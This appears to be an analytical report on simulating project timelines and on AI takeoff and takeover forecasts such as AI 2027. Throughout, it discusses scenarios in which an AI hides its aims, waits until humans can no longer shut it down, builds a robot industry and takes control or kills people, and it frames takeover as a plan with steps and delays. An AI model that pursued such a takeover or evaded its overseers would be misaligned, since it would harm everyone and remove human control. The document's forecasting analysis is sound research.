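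Analysts could test this on ordinary construction plans. After choosing the plan with the shortest estimate, they could ask a separate team to estimate its duration again from scratch. If the second estimate moves back towards the average, most of the plan's apparent advantage was luck. If it stays short, and longer searches keep finding plans that also stay short when re-estimated, there are probably better plans still to find. The test can't catch mistakes both teams share, and human teams may well share assumptions about how quickly anyone can build a factory.

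## How is a whole timeline simulated, and what is the result worth when the inputs are guesses?

The example plan has four steps with three possible durations each, so it can unfold in 81 ways. A plan with a hundred such steps can unfold in about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways. Planners with large networks of steps therefore have a computer simulate a few thousand of these ways, chosen at random, and some forecasters of AI progress now use the same method.

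### Why exact calculation fails for large plans

Multiplying the branches' chances of finishing by a given date, as with the example plan, works only if the branches share no steps before they merge. If they share a step, the planner has to repeat the calculation for each of that step's possible durations, and each further shared step multiplies the number of cases.

Naldi and Flamini (2017), in *Project Makespan Estimation*, cite a proof by Hagstrom that this explosion is unavoidable in general. Unless P = NP, no method can find a PERT network's expected duration, or any percentile of its duration, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. P = NP would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few computer scientists believe. Meyer, Esparza and Offtermatt (2018), in *Computing the Expected Execution Time of Probabilistic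 Workflow Nets*, prove that finding the expected duration is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem whose answers are quick to check. This is true even if every step lasts 0 or 1 units of time and every probability is 1 or 1/2, so rounding the durations coarsely doesn't remove the difficulty.

These proofs concern the worst case. Meyer and colleagues' algorithm found the exact expected time of each of 642 business workflows in milliseconds, and took minutes for harder networks with hundreds of steps. Real projects are often small. The 52 that Naldi and Flamini studied had about 81 activities on average and 437 at most. A takeover scenario with a few dozen steps might well be small enough to solve exactly. Simulation is usually still more practical, because a programmer can add a shared delay or a scarce crew without working out a new exact method.

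### A simulation, step by step

Monte Carlo simulation means drawing random durations for every step many times to see how the plan's total length is distributed. For the example plan, the procedure goes like this:

1. Write down the network, meaning the steps and which of them must finish before others can start. Here three branches lead into one joint step.
2. Give each step a probability distribution. Each branch takes 8, 10 or 18 months and the joint step takes 2, 3 or 7, with the usual probabilities.
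3. Decide which steps share delays. Here none do. If some did, the program would draw the shared cause first and apply it to every step it affects.
4. Draw one duration for each step, for example 10 months for factories, 8 for power, 18 for permissions and 3 for the joint step.
5. Work forward through the network. In this run the branches merge in month 18 and the plan ends in month 21, with permissions on the critical path.
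6. Repeat thousands of times and sort the totals. With 10,000 runs, the 5,000th total is the median and the 8,000th is the 80th percentile, the duration that the plan has an 80 percent chance of not exceeding.

Since the example plan is small, the exact distribution is available as a check on the program.

| Total duration (months) | Chance of exactly this duration | Chance of finishing by then |
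|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 0.8% | 1% |
| 12 | 10% | 11% |
| 13 | 20% | 32% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 32% |
| 17 | 10% | 42% |
| 20 | 14% | 57% |
| 21 | 29% | 86% |
| 25 | 14% | 100% |

The right-hand column is the useful one. Adding up the most likely durations gives 13 months, but the plan has a 32 percent chance of finishing by then. The median is 20 months, and anyone who wants to be fairly sure should allow 21. The plan takes 10 to 17 months if no branch runs long and 20 to 25 if any does, so the mean of 18.3 months falls in a gap where the plan never finishes. A contractor would look near the bottom of the table, while somebody trying to stop the plan should look near the top, where there is an 11 percent chance that it takes no more than 12 months.

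With 10,000 runs, the share that finish within 13 months will usually be within one percentage point of the exact 32 percent, and the average will be within about three days of the true mean. Halving these errors takes four times as many runs. According to Naldi and Flamini, Van Slyke recommended 10,000 runs in the 1960s, when simulating a project with 200 activities took up to 20 minutes on an IBM 7090. By their figures, a good laptop in 2017 could do about two million times as many calculations per second, so computing time is no longer a serious obstacle.

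Errors in the inputs are far larger than this, and extra runs don't reduce them. The chance that the example plan finishes within 17 months is (1 − q)³, where q is the chance that a branch runs long. If q is 25 percent, the plan has a 42 percent chance of finishing in time. But someone guessing the odds of a slow permit can't reliably tell 15 percent from 35 percent, and those values of q give 61 percent and 27 percent.

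Step 3 matters just as much. If the three branches move together half the time, the median falls from 20 months to 17, and the chance of finishing within 13 months rises from 32 to 44 percent, even though the distribution for each step stays the same.

### GAO's house

The method has better inputs when it is applied to an ordinary building schedule. In GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, people who know the work guess the shortest, most likely and longest duration of each task in building a house, as in PERT. For example, they put the drywall at 3, 4 and 6 days. The program then draws each task's duration from a triangular distribution that peaks at the most likely value.

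The conventional schedule gives a finish date of 10 February. In the simulation, the expected finish is 25 February, the chance of finishing by 10 February is about 7 percent, and the chance of finishing by 2 March is 70 percent. Lopsided estimates explain only part of the 15-day difference, at least in the section of the schedule that GAO prints, where the mean durations of the seven tasks add up to only one day more than the most likely durations. The rest must come from tasks elsewhere in the schedule and from merge points.

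GAO also warns that such a range can combine several risks. An interviewee who allows six days for drywall may be thinking of missing materials, slow workers, bad weather, a late design change or several of these, and may have added a margin for problems that nobody can name. The simulation then shows how much spare time to add but not which risk to reduce. This would be a bigger problem for a takeover plan, because the 18 months for permissions could reflect a slow office or an official who has become suspicious. The program treats both as an 18-month wait, although suspicion might end the plan.

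### The takeoff forecast behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI takeoff forecast, published in April 2025, applies the method to the stage before any factories. It simulates the time from the superhuman coder, their imagined fast AI programmer, to superintelligence, an AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. It assumes the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the date in the *AI 2027* scenario. The steps in between are a superhuman AI researcher, which does for research what the superhuman coder does for programming, and a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than any human researcher.

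For each gap between milestones, the simulation starts with an estimate of how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or more chips. It then divides that time by a speed multiplier, the factor by which AI has accelerated research.

| Gap to cross | Time for humans alone: median (80% interval) | Speed multiplier at start and end | Median date of crossing (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
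| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 and 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| On to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 and 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| On to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 and 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The multiplier rises while the AI is crossing the gap, so the program moves it gradually from the first value to the second. Suppose it rises by the same percentage for each month of human-equivalent progress. Then a gap that would take humans H years takes

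calendar time = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the start and end. Four years of human work, with the multiplier going from 5 to 25, shrink to just under five months. The second gap shrinks from 19 years to about three and a half months and the third from 95 years to two. So 118 years of human research fit into about ten months.

The simulated median is longer, at 13 months, probably because the longest gaps are so much longer than the typical ones. For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland use a lognormal distribution, which also fits many construction steps. They considered cases, such as a shortage of suitable training tasks or a missing scientific idea, gave each a probability and blended the results. The other two gaps are lopsided even on a logarithmic scale. For the last one, the short end of the interval is a fortieth of the median and the long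 end is more than 10,000 times the median. This is because research has diminishing returns, and nobody knows how much harder ideas will get to find as it advances. The team later explained that it had crudely inferred the rate of diminishing returns from its estimate for the first gap, so a mistake in that estimate would affect the whole chain, much as a shared delay does.

More than a tenth of the runs end after 2100. Those runs alone push the mean wait above seven years, against a median of 13 months, so the mean would mislead readers about the typical run. The median on its own would not show the chance of a very long wait.

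Four outside forecasters gave a median of 0.55 years for the first gap, nearly double the 0.3 years in the simulation. A disclaimer added in December 2025 says the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

As a project plan, this forecast is a single chain with no merge points, so it cannot show merge bias. Anything research teams wait for, such as chips for experiments, affects the result only through the guessed multipliers. The forecast also covers only software, assumes no growth in the computing power used for training, and stops at superintelligence, roughly where a plan that includes factories and power stations would begin. A physical plan that takes 10 to 25 months adds little to the spread of a calendar date that could fall in 2027 or after 2100, but it accounts for all of the spread when time is measured from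 superintelligence.

### What a critic found in the companion model

The March 2027 starting date had its own simulation, a companion model of when the superhuman coder would arrive. In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal criticized it in detail. The simpler version of the model extended METR's measured trend in time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that AI systems can complete at a given success rate, in this case 80 percent. The model counted the superhuman coder as having arrived when the projected horizon reached a threshold that the forecasters had chosen.

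Much of titotal's criticism concerned one curve, which the forecasters had given a weight of 45 percent. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. The doubling times are 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on, so infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting length, even if that is a billionth of a second.

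The simulation drew many inputs at random but held the 10 percent and the 15 minutes fixed, so its spread of dates left out the uncertainty in the input that mattered most. Titotal also counted nine or more adjustable inputs against eleven data points, and drew six curves that arguably fitted those points. The curves put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The write-up of the more elaborate version of the model described fitting a curve to a research benchmark, but the program instead used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves.

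One test was to run the model backwards, which implied that AI research was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools had sped up research by only 3 to 30 percent. The discrepancy turned out to come from a bug. The program interpolated between a research speed multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the superhuman coder, so halfway along it used √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.1. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.9.

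The team paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing the bug alone moved the median by about nine months. All the corrections, including a few the team found itself, moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability that it would arrive by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent.

The team stood by the curve itself, arguing that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length has, by METR's definition, an infinite horizon, so the curve must shoot upwards at some point if such an AI ever exists. In reply to the point about starting values, it said that if today's horizon were far shorter, today's doubling time should be longer too, because how easy a doubling is depends on the AI's capability, not the date. Both replies are reasonable, but neither justifies the 10 percent figure.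 Titotal was right that the shape of the curve was an assumption with little data behind it. The exercise could still inform decisions, though titotal suggested otherwise, because a 30 percent chance of superhuman coders within two and a half years is a lot to plan for.

### How the forecasts have moved since

The team's later model, from December 2025, covers both the arrival of automated coding and the takeoff after it. With median inputs, the estimated arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Weaker speedups from AI before that milestone accounted for about two of the five years. Revised input guesses, slower growth in chips and staff, and including computing power for experiments added roughly a year each. Only about 0.6 years of the shift came from the measured time horizon growing more slowly than expected, and nearly all the rest came from building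 the model differently.

Takeoff was also slower in the new model. In the old model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the new one, if the AI improves only at choosing experiments, the median doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before, and doublings get faster in 38 percent of runs. Lifland then used his judgement to move his own median for automated coding another year and a half later, to allow for mistakes nobody had spotted yet.

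*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's forecasts with events and found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this figure to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The change came partly from new measurements and partly from Kokotajlo lowering the time horizon he thought the milestone required, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

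By August his median was November 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows how far three people's estimates can differ when they use the same program and evidence.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
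| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

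One method Lifland and colleagues used was to keep only the simulated runs that meet a given condition. In the example plan, suppose at least one of the three branches is still unfinished at the end of month 10. A forecaster can then discard every run in which all three had finished by that point. The remaining 58 percent of runs have a median of 21 months and a mean of 21.75, up from 20 and 18.3 for all runs. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 pushed the date later, because the speedup then grows less steeply between the two dates than in most of the runs kept before.

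Filtering works well when the runs that match the evidence are ordinary ones. Here fewer than one in 25 runs matched, so the answer depends on the extremes of guessed distributions. Such an unlikely observation also suggests that something in the model is wrong, and the team tried several explanations without reaching a firm conclusion. It checked the result against simpler extrapolations that don't use the full model, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

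The evidence behind the update is also uncertain. METR says that much of what it saw could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but then grew uneasy about the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, he writes that extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the speedup. His main objection is that METR measured the automation of AI research, while people who expect superintelligence late mostly doubt a different step. They think an AI that excels at AI research may still lack data from other fields, which takes time to collect. In the team's model, evidence for faster AI research automatically brings the later milestones forward, because the model treats them as more of the same research.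 The objection weakens the 35 to 65 percent more than it weakens the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Fixing a real error in a model improves the reasoning but doesn't guarantee a more accurate date. The bug that the team fixed in 2025 had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. METR then reported a larger early speedup than the repaired model allowed. The flawed version seems to have come closer, probably by luck, because a mistake in one part of a model can offset a mistake in another.

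### What guessed inputs can support

A model built on guesses can still show which guess matters. The August update includes a forecast with only three inputs. It starts from the present coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the part of it above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate until the uplift is large enough for an Automated Coder:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1))

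Kokotajlo guesses a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching the required uplift then takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time to another value that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions.

| Change to Kokotajlo's guesses | Months to wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 44 |
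| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 |

The most speculative input, how good AI must be before a company could do without its programmers, moves the forecast date by four months. Present uplift moves the date by two and a half years, and is the only one of the three inputs that researchers could measure directly today. The METR figure for it is probably too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, and the survey figure is probably too high. Measuring present uplift better would improve this forecast more than thinking further about how good AI must be. In a takeover plan, an analyst might learn from the same exercise that finding out how long permits take would be more useful than refining the factory estimates.

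Writing a forecast as a program also exposes contradictions. Titotal could find the interpolation bug because the team had published its code, and running the model backwards showed that it conflicted with one forecaster's beliefs. Agreement between different calibrations of a model is weaker evidence. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that calibrating the model by time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue gave nearly the same date each time. But he had supplied the guesses for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Three months later, METR's estimate surprised all the forecasters.

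If the people who supplied GAO's ranges have built many houses, a 7 percent chance is evidence of how often such houses finish on time. There is no similar record of AI takeoffs or takeovers, so a 10 percent chance in those simulations describes what the forecaster believes. That belief can be sensible, but another informed person can run the same code with different inputs and get a 90th percentile forty years later, as Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates show.

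Running a simulation more times cannot reveal a step that the planner left out. Until August 2026 the team's takeoff model ignored the time needed to retrain an AI after researchers find a better algorithm, and including it made takeoff somewhat slower. Halstead suspected that there were more such omissions, so in a quarter of his runs he set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts, to account for bottlenecks that nobody had thought of. Suppose the example plan likewise has a one in four chance of hitting an unforeseen problem that makes it take at least 24 months. Its mean duration rises from 18.3 to 19.8 months, and the chance of finishing within 13 months falls from 32 to 24 percent. The one in four chance and the 24-month minimum are guesses too, but leaving them out amounts to guessing that the plan has no missing steps.

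## Are the dates in takeover scenarios systematically too early?

Most people come across the idea of an AI takeover in stories, which give one date for each event, while a simulation produces a range of dates. The date in a story may be the year the writer thinks most likely, the writer's median estimate, or just a date that suits the plot. Whether it is too early depends on which of these the writer meant.

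### What the published dates stand for

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, which its writers thought more likely than the more hopeful ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the AI kills almost all humans in mid-2030. These two dates come from different kinds of estimates.

| Interval in the race ending | Length | The team's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to human-level AI | April 2025 to 2027 | 2027 was the most likely year, but medians were later |
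| Superhuman coder to superintelligence | 9 months | Median of 13 months |
| Superintelligence to the killing of almost all humans | About 30 months | No strong view on the number |

In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario clarifying that 2027 had not been their median. In Filan's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, recorded some months before its release in August 2026, Lifland said a practical reason for keeping the year was that moving the events by a year would have required a great deal of rewriting.

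In the scenario, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder, four months sooner than the median in the forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland. The whole difference comes from the last step. The scenario's superhuman AI researcher arrives a month after the forecast's median date and its superintelligent AI researcher arrives in the median month, but superintelligence follows in December 2027 instead of April 2028.

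Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario's pace during 2027 roughly their median guess, and think events could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. That year's events could then take anywhere from less than three months to five years. They could finish at most ten months early but up to four years late, so their mean duration is longer than a year even if the median is right.

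Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) begins in early 2025 and ends about two years later with an AI in control of the Earth. He offers the story as plausible, not as a prediction, so the two years aren't an estimate. The team behind *AI 2027* published another scenario, Plan A, in July 2026, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it "a wish list", so its dates aren't forecasts either.

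In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, described a scenario in which AI systems take control of the company that built them, spread across the internet and overthrow the US government. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) reports that he thinks this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months but stresses how uncertain the timing is. He gives a one in three chance that an AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the chance of a takeover within the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Over three years, his estimate rises to nearly 50 percent if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover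 Odds Near 50%*).

A constant risk of 10 percent a year would add up to only 27 percent over three years. If the 10 and 50 percent figures assume the same conditions, which isn't certain, reaching 50 percent takes a risk of about 25 percent in each of the second and third years. The 6 to 12 months are therefore the fast end of Christiano's range, and reporting them as "takeover in 2027" presents a one in ten chance as a predicted date.

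### Does choosing the likeliest next step make a story too fast?

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that this method produces the planning fallacy. Someone who imagines the most plausible next step every time leaves out surprises. Surprises that slow AI down, such as a war, a firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation, could have a larger effect than those that speed it up, such as a breakthrough in hardware.

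Harms praises the scenario, and his own most likely date for humans losing control is 2028. His criticism concerns the gap between the most likely date and the median. He puts the median for events of this kind at around 2030 or 2031. When he wrote, forecasts for human-level AI on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold had a similar gap, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

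An example from Lifland's interview shows how scenarios leave out surprises. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month never includes such an event, but the chance of getting through 30 months without one is only 40 percent. If each event caused an average delay of six months, a figure invented for illustration, the story would be more than five months too fast.

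The example plan has the same problem. Its most likely durations add up to 13 months, but its most likely total is 21 months. So adding up the most likely duration of each step doesn't always give the most likely end date, let alone the average one.

One of Lifland's two replies to criticism of this kind is that the team chose 2027 from its overall view of when such AI would arrive, not by adding up steps. Nearly everyone on the team thought 2027 was among the most likely years. This is a good but partial answer. Given this, Harms's argument can't show that 2027 is earlier than the most likely year, only that it is earlier than the median, which the team has said itself.

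The other reply is that "most likely" has no clear meaning for a whole story. Lifland gives the example of the AI's goals. The writers thought the particular goals in the story had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right, because any specific guess about an AI's goals is improbable. They first decided whether the AI would share human goals, then picked specific goals that fit that answer. If they had compared every possible set of goals one by one, they might have written a different story.

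Choosing the likeliest option can also make the dates in a story far too late or too early, depending on how the writer puts the question. Suppose a research breakthrough has a 10 percent chance of arriving each month. If the writer asks each month whether it will arrive that month, the likeliest answer is always no, so it never happens in the story. If the writer instead asks which single month is the most likely, the answer is the first, because the breakthrough can happen in a later month only if it hasn't happened already. The median is the seventh month and the mean is the tenth.

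Lifland says the team tried to avoid a story in which too little happens, and that it probably should have gone further. Harms's argument is therefore weaker for events that may or may not occur, but it is much stronger for steps that somebody has to finish, such as building a factory, because their durations are right-skewed.

### How much of the gap applies to a single storyline?

In the example plan, the expected duration is about 5.3 months longer than the 13 months calculated from each step's most likely duration. Skew accounts for 2.25 months of the difference (1.5 in the branch and 0.75 in the joint step), and merging accounts for the other 3.1.

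A story usually follows one thread. Skew affects every duration along that thread, so the part of the gap caused by skew applies in full. That part could be much larger in a real plan, since records of finished projects show far more skew than the example does. Merge bias matters only where the thread has to wait for something in the background of the story.

In *AI 2027*, merge bias can arise only after the research milestones of 2027, when the AI needs robots, factories, raw materials, energy and permission to expand. Permission can hardly delay anything, because by mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept the AI's recommendations. But the industrial items could easily delay one another. The scenario puts them on one schedule, in which mining equipment and solar panels arrive in time for the factories that need them. If merge bias affects the scenario, it most likely comes from these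 industrial items.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate a duration by subtracting one median date from another. Lifland pointed out to Filan that his median dates for two milestones, an automated coder and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. This is possible because, when durations are skewed, the median of their total can differ from the sum of their medians. Suppose each of two successive stages independently takes 1 year with probability 60 percent and 10 years with probability 40 percent. The median for each stage is 1 year, but both stages are short only 36 percent of the time, so the median date for the second milestone is year 11. Subtracting the two median dates gives 10 years for a stage whose own median is 1 year.

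Subtracting one published median from another to get a takeover duration will therefore tend to overstate the typical gap between the events. This error doesn't cancel the one from adding most likely durations, because it is in the reader's calculation, not in the scenario.

### Why does the takeover come so long after superintelligence?

Filan asked why an AI that was far better than humans at everything would need two more years. Lifland answered that the team didn't "feel strongly about the exact number" and hadn't thought much about the timing. His reasons for a long interval were that the AI needs to build an industrial base that can keep it running without people, and that it loses little by waiting until it is extremely sure of success.

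Lifland thinks the few galaxies that move out of reach every year are too small a share of what the AI could eventually have to give it much reason to hurry, though some people argue otherwise. The main danger in waiting is that humans might take back control, which the AI in the story knows is very unlikely. The team also considered freak natural events, such as a solar flare or an asteroid.

Lifland conceded it is a little odd that the AI must be very confident that humans won't change their minds but not yet confident that it can do without them. Filan suggested that something other than intelligence must set the pace at this stage, probably the time needed to build things, and Lifland agreed that this was the basic logic.

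A wait can absorb earlier delays if it ends on a fixed date, but not if it always lasts a fixed time after the previous step. Suppose the planner in the example plan decides to act in month 24, or as soon as the site is running if that happens later. The site takes longer than 24 months only 14 percent of the time, so the wait absorbs nearly all the delays and the plan ends after 24.1 months on average. If the planner instead always waits until six months after the site starts running, the average is almost the same, at 24.3 months, but the plan can take anywhere from 16 to 31 months. Adding up the most likely durations and the wait would give 19 months, which is more than five months too early.

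Lifland's account fits the second kind of waiting better, because the AI acts only once it is sure that its industry can sustain it. If building that industry takes longer than it does in the story, the end date would be later. The 30 months are a reasonable guess at an interval nobody has estimated carefully, and whether they are too short depends on how quickly the AI could build that industry.

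### How quickly could robots multiply?

In the scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans everything and normal rules don't apply. By the end of that year the zones are producing a million new robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and that it grows faster than that because it can trade with humans.

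Kokotajlo and colleagues support this with several comparisons. The human economy doubles about every twenty years, and the fastest-growing countries have doubled theirs in less than ten. A modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might copy itself in that time if it had enough raw materials. Some plants and insects double in weeks. They admit that the matter is hard to predict, and their comparisons range from a few weeks to twenty years.

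A target number of robots makes the effect of the doubling time easier to see. Lee, a technology journalist, thinks robots could replace people at a scale of 100 million to a billion. The table starts from the scenario's output of a million robots a month at the end of 2028, leaves out robots the zones built before then, and assumes steady growth in output.

| Time for robot output to double | Robots built by mid-2030 | When the 100 millionth is built |
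|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 24 million | Late 2032 |
| 1 year | 32 million | Autumn 2031 |
| 6 months | 61 million | Autumn 2030 |
| 3 months | 270 million | Early 2030 |

Output would have to double about every four and a half months to reach 100 million robots by mid-2030. The scenario doesn't include a target, and an AI with well-designed factories might need far fewer. But if it did need 100 million and output doubled once a year, the scenario's end date would be more than a year too early.

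Reaching the first million robots a month is a bigger leap. Companies were making perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year at the time of Lee's discussion. A million a month is 1,200 times as many, or just over ten doublings, which would take a decade at one doubling a year. The scenario gets there by the end of 2028, largely by converting existing factories, as many countries did in the Second World War. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect superintelligent managers to do it faster than wartime governments did. That is plausible for assembly lines, which already exist in large numbers, but harder to believe for chip factories and large transformers, which typically take 19 months or more to get today. A single round of new equipment would use up most of the time between early 2028 and mid-2030, unless the AI could greatly shorten those waits or make do with existing chip factories and grids.

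### Could AI do without humans by then?

The story's AI waits until it no longer needs people, and estimates of when that might be possible vary by decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when it might happen. Their strict test is whether AI systems with their own factories, mines and robots could keep growing in number even if every human died.

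| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | |
| Within 20 years | | Less than 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | | 10 to 20% |

Both count from the day of the discussion, so their figures include the wait for much more capable AI and can't be compared directly with the scenario's 30 months. One of Lee's estimates starts later, from a working prototype of a robot with human abilities. He thinks getting from there to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years, four to eight times as long as in the scenario.

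Lee's estimate rests on what he has seen as a reporter. Six years before the discussion, he visited a company whose delivery robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Driverless taxis work too, but will take years to replace most ordinary ones. Some causes of delay, such as thin profit margins and slow regulators, would matter less to an AI with political control. But a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out isn't much use to an AI either, and engineers learn how long a motor lasts by running it.

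He also worries about unwritten knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on that knowledge beforehand because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest quickly by reading and experimenting. Her second point is only partly convincing on timing, because experiments on physical machines don't speed up when the AI thinks faster.

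The strict test is also a very large merge point. Self-sufficiency requires AI to handle every task in the supply chain, so it arrives only when AI can do the slowest one. Lee points out that robots can often do 99 percent of a job and still need a person for the rest, perhaps at one particular mine in Chile. If AI could use people for the last few tasks, the milestone would arrive much sooner. Suppose ten tasks each had the same possible durations as a branch of the example plan. If all ten must finish, there is a 94 percent chance that the wait is the full 18 months. If people can fill in for any two of them, the chance falls to 47 percent.

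Cotra thinks an AI civilisation might need only thousands of people, with cameras and earpieces, following instructions. Lee guesses tens of millions, but he thinks even a civilisation that depended on that many people would be possible a decade or more before a fully self-sufficient one. He also hopes people would refuse. Cotra suggests that once the number is down to hundreds or thousands, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough.

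The strict test therefore matters much more for some end events than for others. Cotra presents self-sufficiency as a requirement for an AI that wants to kill everyone and survive. Controlling the world's main decisions and resources doesn't require it, and in Clymer's story the AI relies on human collaborators while it outpaces what is left of human governments. The evidence from robots and factories is a good reason to think that the 2030 killing in *AI 2027* comes too early. It is much weaker evidence that December 2027 is too early for humans to lose control, because the story has no robot economy at that point.

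### Reasons the dates may be too late

The story's point of no return comes at the end of 2027, so readers who take 2030 as its takeover date will think there is more time to act than the writers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six clocks that people confuse with one another, including the time until humans are out of the loop in AI research, until a visible takeover and until everybody is dead. An error in one clock doesn't necessarily mean an error in another.

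The AI's deliberate waiting could also be shorter. In the story, it could attempt a coup in December 2027 but holds back because humans could probably still shut it down. It can wait because it has no serious competitor, as one company is months ahead of all the others and the two most powerful AIs come to an agreement. Harms, however, expects the leading companies to stay close together. An AI that feared a rival, or expected its makers to discover its aims, would have a reason to act before it was ready. It would probably be more likely to fail, but if it succeeded, the takeover would be shorter than in the story.

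A takeover could also happen sooner if AI found a shortcut. Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots if superintelligent systems in a datacentre directed laboratory work that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks the technology might take decades to develop. Neither has much evidence on this. A scenario has to leave out any method its writers can't describe, so its date could be too late for the same reason as an estimate from an analyst who has seen only some of the plans.

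Forecasters have also shortened their timelines recently. Harms predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast, and for a while measurements supported his prediction. But since METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues have estimated that AI's speedup of research is ahead of the scenario's schedule.

Other people have moved less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some readers now treat superintelligence that year as the default. He thinks humanity could realistically pass the point of no return in 2027 but probably won't. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion in which the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full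 automation is 2040.

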